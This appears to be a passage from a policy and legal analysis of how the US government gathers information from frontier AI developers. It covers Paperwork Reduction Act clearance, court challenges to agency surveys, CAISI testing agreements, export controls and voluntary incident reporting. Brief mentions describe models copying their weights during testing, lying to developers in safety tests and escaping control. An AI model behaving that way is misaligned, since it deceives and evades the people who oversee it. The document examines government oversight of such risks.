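BIS never finalised the rule and does not appear to have formally withdrawn it. Trump's revocation ended the President's instruction to collect the reports, but it left in place section 705 and the 2012 order that delegates the section's powers to the Commerce Department. On that authority alone, BIS could have continued with the rule or sent developers another survey.

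In June 2025, under the new administration, BIS published the first notice to renew its generic clearance. It received one comment, which it described as unrelated to the collection. The administration thus took the steps needed to keep available the procedure BIS had used in January 2024, but made no public move to use it again for frontier AI. This suggests that the reports stopped more because of political choice than because of paperwork law.

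Later administration actions have not revived the reporting duty. Executive Order No. 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from December 2025, directed the head of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, to open a proceeding to consider whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An order of June 2026 led to a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. In August the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the system's text and legal basis because the White House had declined to publish its contents or name the companies taking part, according to the group's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026).

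The administration has been willing to use compulsory powers against a frontier developer. Protect Democracy recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to suspend worldwide access to two of its models. The department used export controls, which BIS also administers, and lifted them on 30 June.

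## How companies can challenge a demand for information in court

No frontier developer sued over Biden's reporting requirements, so the best evidence of how such a case would go comes from court cases over other government demands for information. Bitcoin miners, universities, social media companies and small businesses have all contested such demands in court in recent years.

A company can refuse to answer and defend itself later, or it can sue before the answers are due. Refusing a subpoena carries little risk, because the agency usually needs a court order before anyone can punish the company. Refusing is riskier under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which makes wilful refusal a crime. Few company lawyers would want to test a legal argument about that statute by refusing, because their chief executive could be prosecuted.

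A company that sues before the agency tries to enforce its demand usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). This 1946 statute lets courts set aside agency action that is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the agency did not reason properly about its decision. Because lawsuits can take years, the company will ask for a preliminary injunction, which blocks the demand while the case continues. If the deadline is days away, it can first ask for a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts 14 days. To get either order, the company must show that it will probably win and that without the order it would suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge also considers the public interest and any harm the order would cause the government.

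A win may protect only the companies that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions protecting people outside the case. It left open whether judges can set aside an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. In most industries, this limit would mean the agency could still question many other companies. But there are so few frontier AI developers that one trade association could sue on behalf of nearly all of them.

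### Suing over the clearance

A company that ignores an uncleared questionnaire can rely on the PRA's public protection provision. Under the ordinary procedure, this delays the demand by at least three months while the agency gets clearance and asks again.

An approval that OIRA has already given is harder to challenge. The PRA bars courts from reviewing a decision by OMB to approve, or not act on, a collection "contained in an agency rule". If BIS had finished its 2024 rule on quarterly reports, developers could not have asked a judge to overturn OIRA's approval of the reports. But the bar does not mention standalone questionnaires, such as the survey BIS sent in January 2024. In 2018, in an earlier round of Gilbert Hyatt's litigation, the Ninth Circuit read the bar as covering only rules.

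The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the bar on judicial review in July 2025. Two tax preparers argued that an Internal Revenue Service form asked for more than the tax code allowed, and the government replied that OMB's approval put the form beyond review. The court rejected the government's argument in *Adam Steele v. United States* (Childs, 2025). It held that judges may not second-guess OMB's view that information has practical utility, but they can decide whether the agency had the legal authority to ask for it. The preparers still lost because they had dropped the same claims in an earlier lawsuit.

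Childs sometimes describes the bar on judicial review without limiting it to rules, so the government could argue in court in Washington that it also protects approvals of stand-alone questionnaires. Either way, a developer can go to court if it thinks a question has nothing to do with national defence, but if it only thinks the question is useless, it has to persuade OIRA through comments or a petition.

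A ruling that an agency lacked authority to demand information lasts longer than a ruling that it lacked clearance, because the agency cannot fix the problem by redoing its paperwork and has to find another statute or ask Congress to pass one. To defend its authority under section 705, the government would rely on the wide discretion that the section gives the President.

### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

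The closest precedent for a suit over an AI survey concerns a survey by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency. On 24 January 2024, EIA asked OMB for emergency clearance to survey the electricity use of cryptocurrency miners, companies that run warehouses of computers to earn Bitcoin and similar currencies, and OMB approved the request two days later. The survey was compulsory and went to 82 companies, according to Rowe (2024). They had to submit their first answers by 23 February and more on the last Friday of every month.

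On 22 February the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued in federal court in Waco, Texas. EIA had justified the emergency by saying that a rising Bitcoin price could encourage more mining during a cold snap, when electricity demand was already high, and that this could harm the public by unsettling power markets. The plaintiffs replied that miners are among the first users to cut their consumption in a cold snap, as Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) recounts. They also alleged that political pressure lay behind the survey, citing an executive order on digital assets and the concerns of several members of Congress, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy*.

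The Sierra Club, an environmental group that filed a brief in the case, argued that EIA already had the authority to collect the data and needed it to prevent outages and price spikes the following winter. That timetable weakens the argument that there was an emergency, because an ordinary clearance begun in January would have finished before the winter.

At a hearing on 23 February, the government offered not to enforce the survey until 25 March and to keep any answers sealed. It also argued that the cost of complying was trivial, because EIA estimated that the form would take 30 minutes. The judge ruled for the miners the same day. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) points out that the promise bound only EIA and did not address the cost of preparing answers. The plaintiffs said they had already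 spent more than 40 hours, and the court called the 30-minute estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading".

The cost mattered because a company generally cannot recover it from the federal government. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, typically treats such costs as irreparable harm. Nearly any burdensome survey would cause such harm, so a developer with a choice of courts would have good reason to sue in Texas.

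On the merits, the court found that EIA's facts "fall far short" of justifying an emergency. The court discussed this question in one paragraph and treated likely public harm as the only basis for emergency clearance. OMB's rule also allows clearance on other grounds, including an unanticipated event. An agency that surveyed frontier developers after a serious AI incident could therefore make an argument that the Texas court did not address.

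The order stopped the government from requiring the plaintiffs or their members to respond and from collecting the survey's data. It also made the government seal the answers it already had. EIA withdrew the survey on 26 February, 31 days after OMB had approved it. The parties' *Notice of Agreement* (2024), filed on 1 March, set these terms:

- EIA would destroy every answer it had received.
- It would publish a new notice with a 60-day comment period, and use ordinary clearance for any later survey of miners.
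- The government would pay the plaintiffs $2,199.45 for fees and costs, without admitting that it had done anything wrong.
- The plaintiffs could challenge any future survey.

EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension; Withdrawal* (2024), published on 14 March, then cancelled an earlier proposal to run the survey for three years. If EIA had published the replacement notice that day, it could have received approval in mid-June at the earliest, almost four months after the first answers had been due.

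The case does not bind other courts. The judge ruled one day after the miners sued, before the government had filed a full defence, and the parties settled before anyone could appeal. Still, the case shows that an emergency survey can be easy to stop.

### EIA's surveys of data centres

EIA has been more careful with AI data centres, whose owners could bring much the same lawsuit. In March 2026 it announced three voluntary pilot studies and identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA 2026). The next month, EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that the pilots had to be voluntary because it was using a generic clearance (EIA 2026). It planned to follow them with a compulsory national survey, for which it would issue the notices the PRA ordinarily requires.

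The first of those notices appeared on 27 November. EIA proposes to question about 1,400 data centres a year, each with a computing capacity of at least one megawatt. It estimates that responding will take them a total of 12,200 hours, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). That is about 8.7 hours per response, or 17 times the estimate that the Texas court ridiculed. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. EIA does not say in the notice whether data centres will have to answer.

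The two strongest arguments in the miners' case would therefore fail against this survey, since EIA is not claiming an emergency and has given a more believable estimate of the burden. EIA also has a good case that it has the authority to run the survey, because a 1974 statute lets it require data from businesses engaged in "major energy consumption". Senator Warren's office cited that power in urging EIA to act. But the power is limited to energy, so if EIA asked a developer what its models had done in safety tests, the developer could argue that the statute did not cover the question. Under Childs's ruling, a court could agree even if OMB had approved the question.

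However, EIA still uses emergency clearance. On 11 February 2026 it requested emergency clearance for a survey about backup generators, to be sent to air-permit offices in every state, the District of Columbia and five territories. OMB approved the request the next day, partly to comply with executive orders that EIA had cited, including President Trump's December 2025 order on AI. A week later EIA raised its burden estimate from one hour per office to five.

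In May, 11 state attorneys general objected in a comment on EIA's plan to extend the survey, *Comments of the Attorneys General of Maine, California, Colorado, Delaware* (2026). They questioned whether there was any emergency and argued that the 1974 statute covers "persons" who own or operate facilities, and that this term does not include states. They filed the comment four days after the date EIA had set for the first answers. If nobody sues in time, an agency can still collect data under an emergency clearance with a weak justification.

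### A survey that had clearance and still failed

A survey that has gone through ordinary clearance can also be challenged in court. On 7 August 2025 President Trump gave the Education Department 120 days to start collecting detailed data on race in college admissions. The department published its first notice eight days later, without the questionnaire, and received more than 3,400 comments. OMB approved the survey in December. Colleges had until March 2026 to supply data for the current year and the six before it.

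Seventeen states sued on 6 March, arguing that the department lacked authority, had violated the PRA and had acted arbitrarily. According to a filing by the states that accompanies MLex's *US states push for injunction against government's data demands targeting colleges* (2026), the government's position was that a court could not examine the facts behind an agency's certification that it had complied with the PRA.

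The states won on 3 April, but only on the third argument. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, found that the survey's subject fitted "squarely" within the department's authority. The judge also thought the PRA claim was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Law Review. The judge ruled for the states because the department had produced the survey in a "rushed and chaotic manner". Staff had begun their response to each group of objections with the same statement about the President's deadline, and had dropped the expert panels they normally used to test new questions. The office in charge had shrunk from about 100 people to 13 by the government's count, or three by the states'.

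LexBlog notes that the injunction covered only public institutions in the 17 states. Three weeks later, Saylor gave the same relief to another 178 colleges, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Colleges Excused From Federal Admissions Diversity Survey* (2026). Colleges that had not gone to court still had to answer the survey.

This ruling may matter more to AI oversight than the miners' case because presidents often set deadlines, as Biden did for the reports from AI developers. Under Saylor's reasoning, such a deadline does not excuse an agency from addressing serious objections. An understaffed agency is more likely to rush, so understaffing can lead to a lost lawsuit as well as slower work. But Saylor also wrote that the law does not require a lengthy process for every change, so an agency could still move quickly if it published its actual questions and responded to the substance of the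 comments.

### The Fourth Amendment and *Morton Salt*

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and it gives companies some protection against demands for their records. The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had obtained a court decree against salt producers over their pricing, and it later told them to file detailed reports showing that they were obeying. The companies called this a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and set out a test that judges still use:

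- The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
- The demand is not too indefinite.
- The information is reasonably relevant.

The Court said the agency can investigate without suspecting anyone, "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

Most questions to frontier developers would easily pass this test. "How many operations did you use to train this model?" is definite and relevant to a study of computing capacity. "Provide all records of concerning behaviour" would be much easier to challenge, because a developer may have millions of logs and no agreed definition of "concerning". The authority part of the test raises the same national defence argument as the challenge under the statute, so a developer that lost that challenge would probably lose on this part too.

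When a company wins a challenge, the court usually narrows the demand. In March 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed a law firm, Covington & Burling, for the names of almost 300 clients whose files hackers might have accessed. The firm refused, and the agency went to court in January 2023. That July, a judge ordered the firm to hand over seven names. The dispute took 16 months, and some frontier AI models become outdated in less time than that.

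Continuing duties to report raise a harder question than single demands. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions to the Treasury, a precedent that favors the government. But in 2019, a federal judge sided with Airbnb and blocked a New York City law that required booking platforms to hand over data on all their hosts every month. The judge objected to the scale of the demand and to the lack of any link to suspected violations. The city later settled for less data.

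BIS's proposed quarterly reports were closer to the bank rules, since they covered a few large companies and specific activities. The clause most open to challenge let BIS ask about anything else bearing on a model's safety and reliability. BIS could have answered that companies would receive specific questions each quarter and could object to any that went too far.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and companies have used it with growing success to challenge disclosure laws. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make a business disclose plain facts about its products, but much stricter about laws that make it give opinions on controversial subjects.

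This difference decided *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and the state's attorney general published the reports. X, formerly Twitter, sued in September 2023. The trial judge refused an injunction, but in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment because they made a company state its views on contested political questions. In February 2025, 17 months after X sued, California agreed not to enforce them, but X won relief only from the disputed questions.

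xAI, another company controlled by Elon Musk, tried a similar argument against California's training-data law, which makes developers publish a summary of the data behind their generative AI systems. It sued at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. A summary of datasets is much nearer to a plain fact about a product than a company's definition of extremism is.

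Both laws require publication. A requirement to report confidentially to an agency is easier to defend, because it does not force a company to tell the public anything. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's First Amendment challenge to reporting its holdings, partly because the agency was the only audience. If every compelled answer to an official had to meet the strictest constitutional test, the government would find it hard to justify requiring tax returns and bank reports.

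Courts can still block a demand for information even when the government keeps that information confidential. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to disclose their major donors confidentially to the state. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked another California law, which required online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. State law kept those reports confidential too, but the court objected to making companies give opinions about speech.

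An agency could reduce this risk by asking for facts about what happened, such as whether the model copied its weights to another machine during testing. If the agency instead asked how likely the model is to spread dangerous ideas, a developer would have a respectable case for refusing, because answering would mean giving an opinion about speech. The objections that Mark and Scher discuss, over government control of whether a model or a piece of research can be released, hardly arise here, because a company that has filed a report can still publish what it likes.

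A company can also argue that an agency is demanding information to punish it for its speech. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. A developer that had criticised the administration's AI policy might make the same argument against the FTC's current demands, but it would need evidence of a retaliatory motive.

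### Trade secrets and promises of confidentiality

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides and objected when a 1978 law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

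Whether the government's use or disclosure of Monsanto's data could be a taking depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted it. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. There was no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978 Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit data anyway, in return for permission to sell its pesticides.

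A developer that answers a BIS survey knows that section 705's promise of confidentiality has a national-defence exception, so the government would argue that it is in the same position as Monsanto after 1978. The developer could reply that Monsanto received a licence in exchange for its data, while a company gets nothing for answering a compulsory survey. The Supreme Court gave this kind of argument some support in 2015, when it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for part of the crop.

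A trade-secret claim rarely delays an agency. The Supreme Court did not stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using Monsanto's data, and told the company to seek compensation afterwards. Companies have done better against laws that would make their secrets public. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led to the publication of each cigarette brand's ingredients. A government that keeps the information confidential avoids most of the risk of losing such a case, but gives up the public scrutiny that disclosure would allow.

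The xAI case shows that a company also has to be specific about the trade secrets it says are at risk. The judge accepted that details of training data could be trade secrets in principle, but found xAI had not shown the law would expose any of the company's own secrets.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

A clear statute from Congress would answer the objection about authority, but the Corporate Transparency Act shows that a reporting law can still have little effect. Congress passed the Act in January 2021 to expose anonymous shell companies. The Act required most small companies to report their real owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau. The reports were confidential, and wilful failure to file was a crime. The reporting rule took effect in January 2024, and about 32 million existing companies had until the start of 2025 to comply.

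Small businesses sued in several states, arguing that Congress had no power to regulate companies merely because they existed, and that the reports were unreasonable searches. The government replied that Congress can regulate commerce and that anonymous companies help people launder money. In March 2024 a judge in Alabama ruled the Act unconstitutional, but excused only the plaintiffs from complying. On 3 December a judge in Texas blocked it nationwide, four weeks before the deadline.

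An appeals court lifted the Texas order on 23 December 2024, and other judges of the same court restored it three days later. The Supreme Court suspended the order on 23 January 2025, but a second Texas order kept the reporting requirement on hold until 18 February. The Treasury then set a new deadline of 21 March. The litigation had postponed the main deadline by about 11 weeks.

Under the new administration, the Treasury said on 2 March that it would not enforce the Act against American citizens or domestic companies. On 21 March, the day the reports were due, it issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States, and so nearly all the companies that had been required to report. The Treasury relied on a clause that lets its Secretary exempt classes of company whose reports would not serve the public interest.

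A federal law on AI reporting could fail in the same way. Developers would not need to win in court if they could delay the first deadline until a friendlier administration took office. If the law included a broad power to grant exemptions, that administration could use it to nullify the law without asking Congress. Legislators could make this harder by writing the reporting duty into the statute and leaving out the power to exempt, though a President could still decline to enforce the duty.

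In December 2025 a federal appeals court reversed the Alabama decision and upheld the Corporate Transparency Act. By then American companies had been exempt from it for almost nine months.

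## How the federal government gets information without a general reporting rule

The federal government learns a good deal about frontier models without a reporting law. Several developers let officials test their models before release. Companies answer detailed questions when they seek an export licence or a government contract. Anthropic and OpenAI have also voluntarily reported dangerous findings to the government. Most of these exchanges need no clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA).

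### CAISI's testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing office examine their models. The office is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), though most people still know it as CAISI. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

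The new agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A finished model refuses many dangerous requests. If it refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, the tester learns that the safeguard works but learns little about what information the model could provide without it. Testing a version without safeguards shows what a thief could get from stolen weights, or what a user could get by prompting the model in ways that get past its refusals. With a questionnaire, the government could only ask whether the developer had run such a test.

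CAISI can do this testing without clearance because it deals with each company separately and its own staff observe the results. It might need clearance to send all five companies the same questions about their own safety tests, because the five could count as a substantial majority of the frontier industry.

A developer can legally decline to take part. The agreements have still outlasted the compulsory reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024. President Trump stopped that rule within months by revoking Biden's order, while CAISI kept its two agreements and added three. Companies had to do less under the agreements, and a new administration had less to object to. But officials could also rewrite the agreements without asking for public comment, which they could not normally have done with a rule.

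CAISI is in a weak position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as "tiny" and without a permanent leader in November, although MeriTalk's account of the May agreements quotes a newly appointed director, Chris Fall. CAISI's staff were also reporting informally to a White House office. According to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026), the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on what the leading models can do. By November it had stopped publishing its research.

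### The review before release

Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 2 June he signed a similar order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security".

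Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the stages of the review that the order sets up. Officials develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get it early. The government helps choose those partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) administers the tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

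Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a few banks and power companies on 1 March 2027. Government testers could have it from 30 January. If an agency published the first PRA notice for a survey about the model that day, the public would still be commenting on the draft questions when the banks began using the model.

The order does not require anyone to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026), and one clause states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Agencies had until 1 August to write the detailed framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others (SiliconANGLE, *White House,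 AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026).

The White House finalised the framework that month but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that had requested the text, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

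Outsiders cannot check how the framework fits with the PRA because its text is secret. Tests by government staff probably need no clearance, but a standard form for any developer that wants a review probably does. Agencies had only 60 days to write the framework, less than the fastest ordinary clearance takes. The NSA might argue that its part of the work is an exempt intelligence activity.

Keeping the framework secret also hurts companies that have not seen it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A small developer without access to the framework cannot prepare for the review or judge whether joining would help it win early customers.

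No law punishes a developer for staying out of the review, but refusing may still harm its business. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two models ten days after Trump signed the June order. That may have had nothing to do with the review, but it showed every developer what the department could do to a company it was unhappy with. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government review new models before British testers received them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This was also only a request, but a company with federal contracts, export licences and a pending merger or share sale would think carefully before refusing.

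### Export licences and federal contracts

A company that wants to export a controlled chip has to apply to BIS and describe the chip, the buyer and the intended use. If it refuses to answer, it loses the sale. BIS already has PRA clearance for its application form, so it can question thousands of exporters without seeking new clearance each time. It can also attach conditions to an individual licence, such as regular reports on where the chips are. A condition written for one exporter generally falls outside the PRA.

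Export controls also have a firmer legal basis than section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The 2018 export control statute has no expiry date, and it exempts BIS's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual court review. A developer challenging a licence condition would have far fewer of the arguments that worked for the Bitcoin miners.

The newest rule of this kind took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been able to rent such chips overseas without importing them. To comply, a data centre operator has to find out who its large customers really are. If it applies for a licence, BIS also learns who they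 are.

Under the rule, the government may therefore learn more about Chinese training runs than it can require American developers to report about their own. A developer training a model in Texas for its own use exports nothing and needs no licence. BIS has more leverage when an American company builds a data centre abroad. A programme BIS created in 2024 lets approved foreign data centres receive chips without a licence for each shipment, in return for regular reports and on-site reviews. BIS could use similar terms to learn how a developer protects model weights stored overseas. It would be harder for BIS to connect questions about whether the model deceives its testers to the export of a chip.

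The government can also get information through contracts. A standard Defense Department clause requires contractors to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, so a developer that holds sensitive military data could already owe the government a report if hackers steal it. In July 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14319 directed agencies to buy only language models that met its standards for truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors could show how their models handled ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and evaluation results. Where practicable, agencies were to avoid demanding the models' weights.

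An agency needs clearance to put the same reporting clause in every vendor's contract, and the government's procurement rules list control numbers for many such clauses. Officials can negotiate a special term with one vendor without clearance. The bigger limitation is that contracts only cover companies that want the work. A developer with billions of dollars in commercial revenue can turn down a contract if the agency asks for too much, and a company that trains dangerous models but sells nothing to the government has no contract requiring it to report.

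### When companies bring the information themselves

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. They had already told the government. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

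A questionnaire probably would not have produced this disclosure as quickly. Officials would have had to think of the question months in advance, and a form that asked about every conceivable discovery would be impractically long. The companies knew what they had found and whom to call. The PRA does not apply when a company volunteers information nobody asked for, and it probably would not apply if the NSA then asked each company about its own findings.

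The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives legal protection to companies that share "cyber threat indicators", which include security vulnerabilities and signs of an attack. A company must first remove personal information that is irrelevant to the threat. If it follows the Act's procedures, it is protected from lawsuits over the sharing. The information is exempt from public-records requests and keeps its trade-secret protection, and agencies generally cannot use it to regulate the company's lawful activities.

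This partly addresses Hoefer's worry that a candid incident report will end up as evidence against the company that wrote it. But the 2015 Act protects companies for sharing information, and a victim could still sue a developer over the break-in itself. The Act also concerns threats to computer systems. The technical details of an AI agent's attack on another company's network would probably qualify, but a report that a model lied to its developer during a safety test probably would not if nobody's security was at risk. To be protected from lawsuits, companies generally have to send reports to the federal government through the Department of Homeland Security's system, so a phone call to the White House might not be covered.

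Like section 705, the 2015 Act lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 and has depended on short extensions since. A developer that found a serious vulnerability during a lapse would have to either tell the government without the usual protection or wait for Congress to renew the Act. Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent behaviour suggests that they would tell the government anyway, but a smaller company with cautious lawyers might wait.

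### What the Clayton task force has asked for

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that in October called incident disclosure a national security obligation, has tried to make such contact routine. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders are FTC head Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor, and senior Pentagon official Emil Michael. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it can ask companies for information but cannot order them to provide it.

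The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use science, and risks from models that escape control. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

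Its most concrete project is a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Michael is in charge of designing it. The voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the next day also includes channels for reporting "near-misses", events that could easily have become incidents. Hoefer argues that these are valuable because they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, rather than what failed once in an accident.

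Michael's system could need clearance under the PRA if it succeeds. A company can send a free-form account of an incident without clearance, but such accounts are hard to compare, so officials will want a standard template. That template would need clearance if it went to ten or more companies. If officials had published a first notice within days of the October meeting, they could have had clearance by late January 2027, before the 120 days ran out. At the usual pace of six to nine months, they would have it between April and July. Generic clearance might be quicker, if OIRA agreed that a form about AI accidents was uncontroversial.

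At first the task force relied on threats, with its leaders telling companies that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". In mid-November it reportedly switched to urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. The main account, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, is an article on a software vendor's website that relies on an unnamed official, so the details deserve some caution.

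The idea is sensible, but the promise is weak because a task force without statutory authority can't stop an agency from bringing a case, let alone a state attorney general or an injured customer. The task force also includes Ferguson, who heads the FTC, and the FTC sent subpoenas about safety incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic the day before the task force first met. A company that reports an incident to the task force is therefore also telling the head of an agency that is already investigating such incidents, and its lawyers will want more than a recommendation before they agree to be candid.

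The Department of Justice (2026) added another reason for caution on 3 December, when it announced guidance for prosecutors judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department does not want to be a "general regulator" of the technology but intends to prosecute misconduct.

The guidance cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. Trump called the accord morally binding. The auditors report to the board, so the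 accord gives the government no information directly. But it encourages companies to create records that a prosecutor could later demand, and a company that ignored the accord might have trouble persuading the prosecutor that its controls were adequate.

### Weighing the bargain

For some purposes, voluntary access is better than a reporting form. A CAISI tester who notices something odd can try a new attack the same afternoon, while an agency running a survey usually needs OIRA's approval to add a question for all respondents. The tester also sees what the model does, without relying on the developer's description. If the government mainly wants to know whether a new model can break into power stations' computer systems, it would learn more from a month of testing the model than from a year of quarterly reports.

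Testing a model reveals little about the company that developed it. It does not show who can copy the weights, what the developer plans to train next, or how much unsupervised work its internal models do. The government has to ask the company about those subjects, and under a voluntary arrangement the company decides how much to say. The company can also withdraw, and it has the most reason to do so when the results would be embarrassing or would delay a valuable release. The government may therefore get excellent access to most models but none to an exceptional one.

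Officials can discourage companies from withdrawing by hinting at export controls or lost contracts. Such hints may work, but they give the company none of the protections of a formal demand, such as public notice, a burden estimate and an independent check on whether the questions are necessary. They are also much harder to challenge in court than a written order. Anyone who values the PRA as a limit on government power should find such pressure at least as worrying as a slow survey.

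If the NSA runs the same classified tests on every model, the scores should be easier to compare across companies than answers that the companies write themselves. That advantage shrinks if one developer supplies a version without safeguards and another supplies the finished product. Incident reports will probably be the hardest to compare, because each developer decides what is serious enough to mention. A company that reports 12 near-misses may simply keep better logs than one that reports none.

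The government settled for this arrangement because of political choices, not because of the PRA. Those choices were the June order's clause against mandatory licensing and preclearance and the decision to keep the framework private. The PRA had not stopped BIS from sending the leading developers a compulsory survey within 90 days of Biden's order.

Some of the secrecy has good reasons. Attackers could learn where to look from a public report that a model can defeat a common form of encryption, and a developer that knew the NSA's test questions could train its model to do well on them. Neither reason justifies keeping secret the list of companies taking part, or the rules on how long a review lasts and what happens when a model does badly. If officials published those, Congress and the public could at least see which developers had agreed to be tested.

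## How US states, the European Union and other countries collect the same information

The Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) binds only federal agencies, so a state or foreign government can ask every frontier developer the same questions without OIRA's clearance. Several have passed laws specifically to get this information. If the clearance requirement were the main reason the federal government lacks this information, these governments should by now know much more than it does.

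### California's SB 53

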